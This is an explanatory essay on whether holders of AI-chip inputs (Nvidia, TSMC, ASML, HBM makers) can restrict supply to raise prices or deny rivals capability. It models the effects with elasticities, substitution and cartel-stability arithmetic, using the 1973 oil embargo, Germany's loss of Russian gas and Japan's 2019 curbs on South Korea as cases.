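# Whether suppliers of AI chips and other critical inputs can succeed by withholding them together

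## What is supply withholding, and who holds the inputs to AI?

Supply withholding means deliberately supplying less of a good than one could sell. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of backing Israel. By January 1974 the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. In recent years governments have withheld inputs to artificial intelligence, above all the processors that train and run AI models and the machines that make those processors.

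A *holder* is a state or company that controls the supply of an input others need. Often a state and a company hold an input together. For example, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print chip patterns, but the Dutch government decides which of them it may ship abroad. Holders withhold for three main reasons. Some restrict supply to everyone to raise the price. Some want *coercion*, a change of policy in return for restored supply. Others want *denial*, which means keeping a capability from the target. US policy on AI chips for China has aimed at denial. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, as saying of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Coercion and denial conflict, because a government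 that wants to coerce must convince the target that supply will return, while denial works only as long as the shortage lasts.

A *cartel* is a group of suppliers that agree to limit output or fix prices, and an *embargo* is a refusal to supply a named target for political reasons. Both are vulnerable to *defection*, when a member openly or secretly breaks the agreement, and to *outside supply*, which is what producers who never joined can provide.

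### Four tests of success

People who say that an embargo or a cartel "worked" can mean quite different things. Four tests separate them:

1. The members keep the agreement.
2. The target gets less of the input, after counting smuggling, stockpiles and outside supply.
3. The shortage impairs what the target does.
4. The holders reach their aim at a cost they accept.

Where the aim is a higher price, the target is every buyer.

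Members can follow the rules and still fail to reduce the target's supply. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual export licences for several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need. Japanese firms complied but moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea. CSIS, drawing on a World Bank analysis, concludes that this greatly limited the strategic effect of the controls.

A cartel in computer memory got much further, but failed because of the penalties its members faced. Between 1998 and 2002, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon, Micron and other makers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, coordinated their prices. Fixing prices above the market level is a form of withholding because buyers purchase less. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that the cartel artificially inflated prices for PC and server makers, so the agreement held well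 enough to hurt its targets. Infineon, Hynix and Samsung later faced US fines totaling $645 million, Samsung executives went to prison, and in 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million. The firms may still have earned more from the cartel than they paid in fines, because fines do not measure a cartel's earnings. But Micron reported the cartel to the Commission in exchange for immunity, which suggests that the penalties were more than members were willing to accept.

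### The AI chip supply chain

An *AI chip* is a processor designed to train or run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Making one takes many steps in several countries. A few of these steps are *chokepoints*, meaning they have very few suppliers and no quick substitute.

The first step is design. Nvidia, an American company with no chip factories of its own, designs most of the GPUs used for AI, including the H100. The OECD attributes its lead over AMD, the nearest rival, to an early start, strong performance and CUDA, Nvidia's software, which has become the industry standard for running AI work on GPUs. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design chips, mainly for their own data centres. Google has made so many of its own, called TPUs, that it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, according to the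 research group Epoch AI. The largest buyers seem to be relying less on Nvidia. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan puts its share of the leading AI developers' future computing agreements at 39%, compared with more than 80% in 2023–2025, in figures reported in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. All these designers rely on specialised software and licensed circuit blocks, most of which come from Cadence, Synopsys and Arm.

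Companies that design chips without making them hire a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, held a record 72.5% of contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a guide on the website of Taiwan's missions abroad, puts the whole island's share above 78%. TSMC's figure covers chips of every kind and understates its position in AI. Its leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology, though this is the company's own claim and is now two years old. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's most advanced production lines are fully booked, so a customer cut off elsewhere would find little spare capacity there. It also reports that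 sales at SMIC, China's largest foundry, grew 20% in a single quarter of 2026, though from a small base.

An AI chip also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made of stacked layers of DRAM that get data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it at scale. Their market shares can change quickly. Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose by 12 percentage points between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The three firms' shares add up to the whole market within a percentage point, allowing for rounding. In ordinary DRAM, by contrast, a Chinese producer, CXMT, already earns 9% of world revenue, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

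Packaging then joins processor and memory in one module. Specialist firms such as ASE of Taiwan once did most of this work for advanced chips, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do it themselves. Reliable market-share figures are scarce. *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned web analysis, roughly estimates that TSMC and ASE account for three quarters of advanced packaging, and Japan for more than 90% of photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking) and silicon wafers.

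Foundries and memory makers in turn buy their machines from a handful of toolmakers. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and finer patterns require shorter wavelengths. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and serve chip generations from "40 nanometres" down to "7 nanometres". Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and serve the generations from "5 nanometres" onward. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay based on interviews with former US and Dutch officials, ASML makes every EUV machine, about 70 a year, and Nikon of Japan is its only competitor in DUV immersion.

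ASML cannot build an EUV machine alone. Zeiss of Germany has a monopoly on the mirrors, and ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics. The light source has more than 450,000 parts and uses a laser to heat droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build it, working with the German laser-maker Trumpf. Chipmakers also need tools that deposit thin layers on the wafer or etch them away, and American firms such as Lam Research are strong in these. Japan is another source of chipmaking equipment, and in 2023 its government began requiring export licences for 23 types. Chipmaking also depends on raw materials, including rare earths, whose supply China dominates.

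Finished chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out as cloud computing. Epoch AI counts different chips in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. By this measure, the share of the world total held by the five largest owners, all American, grew by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The OECD names only three companies, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as the main suppliers of advanced computing power for rent.

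Legal power over each step lies first with the state where a company produces. Within the European Union, national governments hold that power, so the Netherlands, rather than Brussels, required licences to export ASML's DUV machines in 2023. The United States reaches much further because its *foreign direct product rule* extends American export controls to foreign goods made with US technology. No American ally has a comparable rule. Since December 2024 the rule has covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin chip, and it treats a chip as US-origin if American machines helped to make it. CSIS believes this covers effectively every chip in the world.

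| Step | Main suppliers and share | States with legal power | Source of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 80% of GPUs used for AI (2025) | United States | OECD |
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, over 60% | United States; United Kingdom (Arm) | OECD |
| Fabrication | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% of contract chipmaking (Q2 2026) | Taiwan, South Korea, China; United States through its product rule | The Tribune |
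| Advanced packaging | TSMC and ASE, about 75% (rough) | Taiwan; United States through its product rule | *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% of revenue (Q2 2026) | South Korea; United States directly (Micron) and through its product rule | EconoTimes |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Netherlands; Germany (mirrors, lasers); United States (light source, product rule) | Dylan |
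| Photoresists and wafers | Japanese firms, over 90% (rough) | Japan | *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% of AI computing power (Q4 2025) | United States; the state where the data centre stands | Epoch AI |

### Competing and successive suppliers

The three HBM makers are *competing suppliers*. They sell the same input, so a buyer refused by one can turn to the others. If SK Hynix alone stopped selling, Samsung and Micron would still supply about half the market and would have a strong incentive to expand, so the shortage would last only if all three withheld supply. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia are *successive suppliers*. Each provides a different step in producing the finished chip, so any one of them can stop production by refusing to supply.

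The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed both arrangements in 1838 and found that an agreement between suppliers raises the price when they sell the same good, but lowers it when they sell different components that buyers need together. Suppose buyers would take 100 units of a good if it were free and one unit fewer for each dollar on the price, and suppose production costs nothing. Two competing suppliers, each choosing its output in response to the other's, will sell about 67 units between them at $33 each. If they agree to act as one, they earn most by cutting sales to 50 units, which raises the price to $50. Now suppose that each supplier makes a different component and buyers need both. Each sets its own price at about $33, ignoring the sales the other loses as a result, so the pair costs about $67 and buyers take only 33 pairs. If these two suppliers agree to act as one,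 they lower the combined price to $50 and sell 50 pairs.

Competing suppliers can profit by restricting output together, while successive suppliers who want more money should, if anything, agree to restrict it less. When successive suppliers do restrict output together, their purpose is usually coercion or denial. Any one of them can in principle stop the chain alone, but one reason they need to coordinate is that buyers find ways around a missing step. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and Dutch officials complained for years that American deposition and etching tools were helping Chinese chipmakers compensate, according to Dylan. The American suppliers had to withhold their tools as well to close off that route.

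Suppliers at different stages of production can also block one another. ASML needs Cymer's light source, and making EUV machines depends on a licence from the US Department of Energy, which gives the US government leverage over the Dutch company. A monopolist may therefore have less freedom to withhold than its market share suggests.

### Forms of withholding

The oldest form of supply withholding is the production quota, which limits how much each member of a group makes, whoever the customer is. Oil producers have relied on quotas for decades. An export ban blocks sales to a country or a list of named buyers without limiting production.

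A licence requirement can amount to a ban. When CSIS surveyed the rules after the January 2025 updates, US officials generally presumed they would refuse applications to sell controlled chips to China. Japan did not plan to apply that presumption to its 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment, so two governments with similar lists could let through very different amounts. A licence also doesn't oblige a company to sell. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reports that by late 2026 Washington allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chip to China under licence, but the company had stopped selling it there.

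Holders can also refuse to service machines they have already sold. This matters for lithography because ASML's engineers work alongside its customers' machines and learn only by experience how to do some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of an EUV light source. Since October 2022 the United States has required its citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even where the equipment itself is not controlled. Its allies did not restrict services in the same way, so Dutch and Japanese firms could do work that American competitors could not. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban servicing ASML's DUV machines in China. The Dutch government has formally rejected it, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the bill for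 inclusion in the annual defence package, which had yet to pass.

The newest form of supply withholding is refusing to rent out computing power. A company that cannot import an AI chip can still use one over the internet, in a data centre in a third country. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to tighten controls on such remote access. It also reports that the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department wider powers over cloud rental, has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Nvidia has indicated that it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Customers could therefore still rent Chinese companies up to half of their GPUs.

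## How much does a supply cut hurt a buyer, and for how long?

Quotas, bans and refused licences all reduce the amount of an input that reaches some or all of its buyers. The damage depends on how those buyers and the remaining suppliers respond. A factory can draw on its stockpile immediately, but a rival supplier may need years to build a new plant. The same cut can therefore be painful in the first year and hardly noticeable by the fifth.

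### The effect on price

Suppose a group of holders with a share *s* of world supply cuts its output by a fraction *c*. This removes a fraction *sc* of world supply, and the price rises until buyers taking less and producers outside the group making more together close the gap. Economists measure each response by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by one per cent.

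Call the elasticity of demand *e* (written as a positive number) and the elasticity of outside supply *h*. A price rise of *p* then reduces purchases by *ep*. It also raises outsiders' output by *hp*, but outsiders make up only 1 − *s* of the market, so world supply grows by (1 − *s*)*hp*. The gap closes when

*sc* = *ep* + (1 − *s*)*hp*,

which gives a price rise of

*p* = *sc* / (*e* + (1 − *s*)*h*).

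A 30% cut by a group that controls 90% of supply removes 27% of world output. In the first months, neither buyers nor outsiders can adjust much. If *e* is 0.3 and *h* is 0.2, the price rises by 0.27 / 0.32, or 84%. Over several years, buyers redesign their products and outsiders build new capacity. With *e* at 1 and *h* at 3, the price rise shrinks to 21%. If the group controls only 40% of supply, the same 30% cut removes 12% of world output and leaves far more producers free to expand. These elasticities are illustrative, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values.

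| Group's share of supply | Period | Price rise | Change in group's revenue | Fall in world consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Short run | 84% | +29% | 25% |
| 90% | Long run | 21% | −15% | 21% |
| 40% | Short run | 29% | −10% | 9% |
| 40% | Long run | 4% | −27% | 4% |

The group's revenue rises only if (1 − *c*)(1 + *p*) is greater than 1, so after a 30% cut the price must rise by at least 43%. With the short-run elasticities, a group needs about 56% of the market for that large a rise. With the long-run elasticities, no share is large enough, and even a complete monopolist's revenue would at best stay the same. Profit holds up somewhat better than revenue, because making less also costs less. If production costs half the original price, the short-run profit of the group with 40% of the market rises by 10% even though its revenue falls by 10%.

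The last column is the relevant one for holders who want to deny buyers the input. In the long run, the 90% group's cut raises the price only a quarter as much as it did at first, because buyers have found ways to need less of the input. But buyers still get 21% less of it, because there are too few suppliers outside the group to replace what is withheld.

The formula is exact when the demand and supply curves are straight lines. Otherwise it is an approximation that works poorly for large changes. If the elasticities stay at 0.3 and 0.2 at every price, the 90% group's cut raises the price by about 160% instead of 84%. The other three price rises in the table change by at most about five percentage points. For leading AI chips, outside supply is probably even less responsive in the short run than the example assumes, since TSMC's most advanced production lines are already full.

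### How a cheap input can stop costly production

An input can be a tiny part of a buyer's costs and still be indispensable. In the first five months of 2019, South Korea bought $144 million of the three chipmaking chemicals that Japan was about to restrict (The Daily Star, *The high-tech trade dispute rooted in Japan's wartime history*). The chip industry that depended on them accounted for about a fifth of the country's exports (Makioka and Zhang, 2024, *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*). A chipmaker would pay many times the usual price for such a chemical rather than close a factory. Higher prices therefore do little to reduce demand, and if there is too little to go round, some factories have to stop.

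How much output the buyer loses depends on whether anything can replace the missing input, even badly. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, work this out for natural gas in Germany, which accounted for about 1% of the country's spending. If a fraction *g* of the usual gas remains and the supply of everything else stays the same, their model puts output, relative to normal, at

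[*αg*^(−*k*) + 1 − *α*]^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − *σ*)/*σ*.

Here *α* is gas's share of spending. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, measures how far firms shift from gas to other inputs when gas becomes 1% more expensive relative to them. If *σ* is zero, firms need gas in a fixed proportion to everything else. A 20% cut in gas then reduces output by 20%, however little gas costs, because a fifth of the country's workers and machines have no gas to work with. If *σ* is 0.05, output falls by only 2.7%. If *σ* is 1, which is unrealistically high for gas, output falls by 0.2%.

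A little flexibility protects a buyer against a moderate cut but much less against a deep one, because buyers use up the easy replacements first. With *σ* still at 0.05, the same equation gives an output loss of 36% when half the gas disappears. A group that withholds half of an input can thus do more than ten times the damage of one that withholds a fifth.

Companies also tend to judge *σ* from inside their own plants, where it may be close to zero. A country has more options than a plant, because firms that need little of the scarce input can expand while others shrink, and importers can buy the finished product from abroad. Moll and colleagues call reasoning from the plant to the whole economy a "micro-to-macro fallacy". They also allow that industry's warnings may be lobbying.

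### Cuts aimed at one buyer

Depriving a single country of an input is much harder than cutting supply to everyone. Suppose holders make 90% of an input and refuse to supply a country that uses 10% of world output, but keep producing as much as before. The outside producers, who make the other 10%, can sell all of it to the target, and their old customers can buy from the holders instead. The target still gets as much as it used before, and nobody pays more apart from some extra freight and paperwork.

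If the target needs more than outsiders can make, it has to buy from the holders' customers who are willing to resell. It then pays the world price plus a margin for the reseller's cost and risk. Holders can raise that margin by policing resale, or they can cut their total output, which also hurts friendly buyers. Arab oil producers cut their total output during the 1973 embargo. Oil companies redirected oil from elsewhere to the United States and the Netherlands, and the output cut did most of the damage by raising the price for every importer.

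A good is hard to resell when it travels through a fixed pipeline or, like an EUV machine, needs regular servicing by the maker's engineers. AI chips are small, valuable and easy to ship, so a ban on selling them to one country depends heavily on controlling what other customers do with them.

### Stockpiles

A buyer can measure its stockpile in *days of cover*, the number of days the stock alone could meet normal needs. Industrial countries responded to the 1973 oil shock by founding the International Energy Agency in November 1974, and its members must now hold reserves equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports. The US Congress set up the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government store of crude oil, in 1975.

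A reserve equal to 90 days of imports lasts longer than 90 days unless imports stop entirely. If a cut removes a quarter of imports, the reserve can fill the gap for 360 days. If consumers also reduce their use by 10% of normal imports, the reserve has to supply only 15% and lasts 600 days. By then some of the slower responses will have begun. In the example of the 90% group, a buyer that can wait for the long run faces a price rise of 21% instead of 84%.

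Stockpiling when supply is already short makes the shortage worse. If every buyer of an input tries to raise its stock from 30 days of cover to 45 within three months, purchases rise by about a sixth. With the short-run elasticities used above, this raises the price by a third, more than the 29% rise that the 40% group causes by cutting its output. Rumours of a cut can therefore do as much harm as a real one, at least until buyers have finished stockpiling.

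A supplier can also keep the buyer's stockpile low before cutting supply. In 2021 Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, controlled several gas storage sites in Europe, including Germany's largest, at Rehden, which it deliberately kept almost empty. According to Moll and colleagues, Russia was also withholding nearly 20% of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe. The price of gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of that year to a peak of close to €150 in December, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

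Governments may well stockpile computing power too. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that states expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI development could buy chips beforehand and hide them. China has already stockpiled chipmaking tools and memory in response to American controls. Any agreement that takes a long time to negotiate in public gives the target notice of the restriction and time to prepare.

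### Germany without Russian gas

Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Germany got 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned that an embargo could destroy the entire economy. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted that output would fall by 6% to 12%.

In March 2022, *What if?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, forecast a much smaller short-run loss of 0.5% to 3% of GDP. On television, Chancellor Olaf Scholz called such calculations irresponsible. His government kept buying Russian gas, but Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June and stopped them at the end of August.

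Moll and colleagues later calculated how Germany had coped. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the country lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its average consumption in the same months of 2019–2021. Extra gas from countries such as Norway and the United States, much of it arriving through neighbouring countries, equalled about 33% of earlier consumption. Germans also used about 20% less gas. Together these more than made up for the loss, and Germany stored the surplus.

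Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less. Power stations used only 2% less, not the 45% the economists had expected, partly because French nuclear plants were out of action and a drought had reduced hydropower. Production fell by almost 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass. It barely fell in other industries, although the pessimists had predicted that they would decline too. BASF itself made less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, at its main German site and brought some in from its plants abroad.

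German GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, but shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown with Russian gas, so these figures don't directly measure how much the cut-off reduced output. They do rule out the worst predictions, such as a 12% loss. Output was roughly flat through the winter, so it would have had to grow by about 12% with Russian gas for the loss to be that large.

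Spending on gas offers another check. For a wide class of economic models, the percentage loss in national spending from an import cut is roughly

(initial share of spending + half the rise in that share) × the fall in imports,

with the fall measured in logarithms. Before the event, the economists assumed that imports would drop by 30%, or 0.36 in logarithms, and that gas's share of national spending would quadruple from 1.2% to 4.8%. That gives a loss of about 1%. The share did then roughly quadruple, from about 1% to 4%. By the same rule, a 12% loss would have required Germans to spend around two thirds of their money on imported gas.

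Two of the three economists who did this accounting had also worked on the original forecast, so they were evaluating their own work. But Tarek Hassan, an economist at Boston University who commented on it at the Brookings Institution, agreed that they had been right. His main reservation, in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023), is that good policy was essential. The models assume that users pay the higher price and so have a reason to save gas. A government that held gas prices down for everyone could have got a much worse result.

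It also mattered a great deal that Germany could buy gas elsewhere. If it had had to do without the whole 41%, the production equation with *σ* at 0.05 would put the loss of output at about a quarter. Germany could have coped without the extra months of Russian deliveries. Its gas stores were about 65% full at the end of the winter, and Moll and colleagues calculate that they would still have been about 25% full if Russian gas had stopped at the end of March 2022. Germany had probably overestimated Russia's power over it and softened its policy as a result. A buyer's fear of a cut can thus give a supplier influence that an actual cut would not.

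### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

Japan's licence rules of July 2019 let it stop shipments of the three chemicals to South Korea. *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) finds that Japan never enforced a ban. South Korean firms still changed what they bought within weeks, and in very different ways.

Imports of Japanese photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, jumped by 92% in the month of the announcement as chipmakers hoarded it. Two months later they fell sharply, and total imports for the second half of 2019 were almost exactly normal. Imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning, fell by 82% in the first month and averaged 88% below normal over the following year and a half. Purchases of the third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, dropped by about 17% over the same period.

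Kim's explanation is that buyers stockpile when they depend almost entirely on one source and switch suppliers when they already have others. Japan supplied 94% of South Korea's imported photoresist before the dispute but only 43% of its imported hydrogen fluoride. China and Taiwan gained most of the share that Japan lost in hydrogen fluoride, and South Korean producers filled part of the gap. By that November, ETNews was reporting that Chinese supplies had helped the chipmakers withstand the restrictions.

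The rules may explain part of the difference. Makioka and Zhang note that officials examine hydrogen fluoride more strictly because of its link to chemical weapons. They also found that the photoresist controls covered only grades for EUV lithography, less than 1% by weight of the trade category that includes photoresist. Slow approvals probably contributed to the 82% fall in a single month, which looks too sudden for switching alone to explain.

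Trade categories also make it hard to say how dependent South Korea was in the first place. For fluorinated polyimide, The Daily Star put Japan's share at 94%, Kim's customs data put it at 45%, and the broader category Makioka and Zhang used puts it at 21%. Newspaper figures for dependence on a foreign supplier can be right for either a special grade or the wider product and badly wrong for the other.

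Some of the new sources still had ties to Japan. The value of photoresist imports from Belgium rose roughly tenfold, mostly because the shipments now contained far more expensive grades. Samsung bought six to ten months' supply from a Belgian firm linked to JSR, a Japanese chemical company. Makioka and Zhang count this as successful substitution. Kim does not, because Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time, which suggests that Japanese material was being routed through Belgium. If so, Japan could have blocked it by controlling exports to Belgium as well, though Japanese licences would not have covered material that JSR's partner made in Belgium.

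It is unclear whether any of this hurt South Korea's chip industry. Chip exports fell in late 2019, but world demand for memory was falling too, and Makioka and Zhang call their evidence inconclusive. They also estimate that South Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands almost stopped for one quarter, perhaps because firms delayed buying machines while they were unsure they could get the chemicals to run them. Japan lifted the controls in June 2023. It never withheld the chemicals outright, so the episode is better evidence of how buyers react to a threat than of how they would survive a full cut. By making the threat, Japan lost most of its hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea and gave its customers a reason to keep other suppliers.

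### Chips keep working after a cut

Factories burn gas and use up photoresist, so a shortage hurts them as soon as their stocks run out. AI chips generally last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If suppliers stop selling them to a buyer, its existing data centres can train and run models as before, but the buyer can't add computing capacity.

That would be a mild penalty in most industries, but it is severe in AI because everyone else is growing so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. If a buyer's stock stays frozen while its rivals' stock grows 2.5-fold a year, its size relative to theirs falls to 1/2.5, or 40%, of its starting level after one year and to 16% after two.

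The calculation assumes that the buyer gets no chips from smugglers, domestic factories or outside suppliers. It also assumes that no chips wear out, which is nearly true at first because, at this rate of growth, chips less than two years old make up 84% of the stock when the cut begins. If the buyer still expands its stock by half each year, it keeps 60% of its relative size after one year and 36% after two. Renting computing power abroad would help it further.

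A growth rate of 2.5 may be slightly low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which would leave a frozen buyer with a third of its relative size after a year. Newer chips are also better at some tasks than their raw computing power suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Measured by capacity to run agents, a frozen stock would fall to 22% of its original relative size after one year. But growth could slow if investors lose patience or electricity runs short, which would make the freeze matter less.

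A short interruption does little harm because the damage builds up over time. A buyer that loses six months of growth at these rates and then resumes growing at its rivals' pace is left with about 63% of its former position relative to them, and it can recover if it later buys faster than they do. A holder seeking a quick political concession therefore has less leverage than an oil producer has in winter, while one seeking denial has to keep the agreement going for years.

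### Efficiency as a substitute for chips

A buyer short of chips can try to do more with the ones it has. Better training methods and better data reduce the computing power needed to build a model of a given ability, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, a buyer with 1/*n* of the leader's computing power can match the leader's present models, without any new chips, after log *n* / log *a* years. If the buyer has a tenth of the leader's computing power and the requirement falls sixfold each year, this takes log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

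A tenth is a reasonable figure to use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The rate of progress is far less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets sixtyfold a year from one way of averaging the data, but that figure is for reaching levels that another model has already attained.

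| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Months to make up a tenfold gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 6-fold | 15 | Worked example |
| 10-fold | 12 | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 50-fold | 7 | High end of Epoch AI's range |

The estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so researchers have to draw trend lines through a handful of models. They also vary because a model can do well on a benchmark without being equally good at real work.

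Suppose both sides get the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, but the leader's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year while the buyer's is frozen. The leader's effective computing power, which counts chips and efficiency together, then grows 15-fold a year and the buyer's sixfold. The buyer starts about 10 months behind the leader and is 14 months behind after a year and 18 months behind after two. On these assumptions, each year of complete denial adds only about four months to the delay. That might matter a great deal to a government in a close military race, but it will not keep today's capabilities from the buyer for long.

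The example assumes that efficiency gains help both sides equally, which may be wrong because some improvements work much better in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, compared an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in a small training run and 26-fold in one that used 30 times as much computing power. If most progress is of this kind, a buyer with few chips benefits less from it. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and the paper extrapolates over five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of real models.

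Better data helps the weaker party. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the computing power. Followers can therefore avoid some of the leader's work if they can get access to its models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The open models' developers were still acquiring chips, so this gap indicates how fast followers can catch up, but not how they would do if their supply were cut off completely.

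Buyers also need chips to run models, not only to train them. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, while a few GPUs are enough to run one copy. A country that needs one copy to help design a weapon is very hard to stop once it has the model. A country that wants millions of copies to do its office work or research needs large numbers of chips, and more efficient algorithms help it less. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running models at a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. After a year, a buyer whose stock of chips hadn't grown could then do three times as much work, but rivals with the same algorithms and 2.5 times as many chips could do 7.5 times as much.

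## When do suppliers keep an agreement to hold back?

The damage a supply cut does also depends on whether the suppliers stick to it. A shortage raises the price of whatever is still on sale, so a supplier has the most to gain from selling while the agreement is in force. Economists have studied this problem mainly in private cartels, whose members want only money. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) identifies three problems that cartel members must solve: agreeing on how to share the reduced sales, detecting and deterring cheating, and keeping out new sellers attracted by the high price.

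### How patience can deter cheating

Suppose *n* equal firms sell the same product and have the same constant costs. Together they can earn a monopolist's profit, Π, in each period, or Π/*n* each. A firm that charges slightly less than the others can take the whole market and earn all of Π, but only until the others respond. From then on, all the firms price at cost and earn no profit.

Whether cheating pays depends on the *discount factor*, *δ*, which is what a dollar earned one period from now is worth today. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth Π/*n* + *δ*Π/*n* + *δ*²Π/*n* + …, which adds up to Π/[*n*(1 − *δ*)]. Cheating is worth Π. Firms therefore keep the agreement if

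Π/[*n*(1 − *δ*)] ≥ Π, or *δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

A period is the time the other suppliers take to notice cheating and respond. The last column of the table shows how long this can take before cheating becomes more profitable than holding back, if firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

| Number of firms | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period | Longest delay at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
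| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 4.3 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 1.1 years |

By this reasoning, small cartels should be very hard to break. The other members would notice within weeks if one firm took over the whole market.

Unequal firms find it harder to keep an agreement. A firm with a share *s* of the profits keeps the agreement only if *δ* is at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest member is the most tempted to cheat. Micron has about 18% of high-bandwidth memory revenue, so its threshold would be 0.82, compared with 0.67 for three equal firms. Micron's real temptation would be weaker, because it could not quickly build enough factories to supply everyone.

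A risk that the profits will end anyway weakens an agreement in the same way impatience does. If ten firms discount at 10% a year and need a year to catch a cheat, the discount factor *δ* is 0.91, which is just enough to sustain the agreement. If there is also a 5% chance each year that a new producer will wipe out their profits, the effective discount factor falls to 0.86, and each of the ten would do better to cheat now.

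### Secret sales

This calculation assumes that the others always find out when a member cheats. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that finding out is the hard part. A member who cuts prices openly gains little because the others match the cut, but one who secretly discounts for selected customers can gain a lot.

If a rival has a 1% chance of learning about each discount, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out, and one who gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. A seller with a few very large customers runs much less risk. Stigler therefore expected cartels to keep to their agreed prices with small buyers and give discounts to large ones. He also expected cartels to succeed when selling to governments that open sealed bids in public, since this exposes anyone who undercuts the agreed price.

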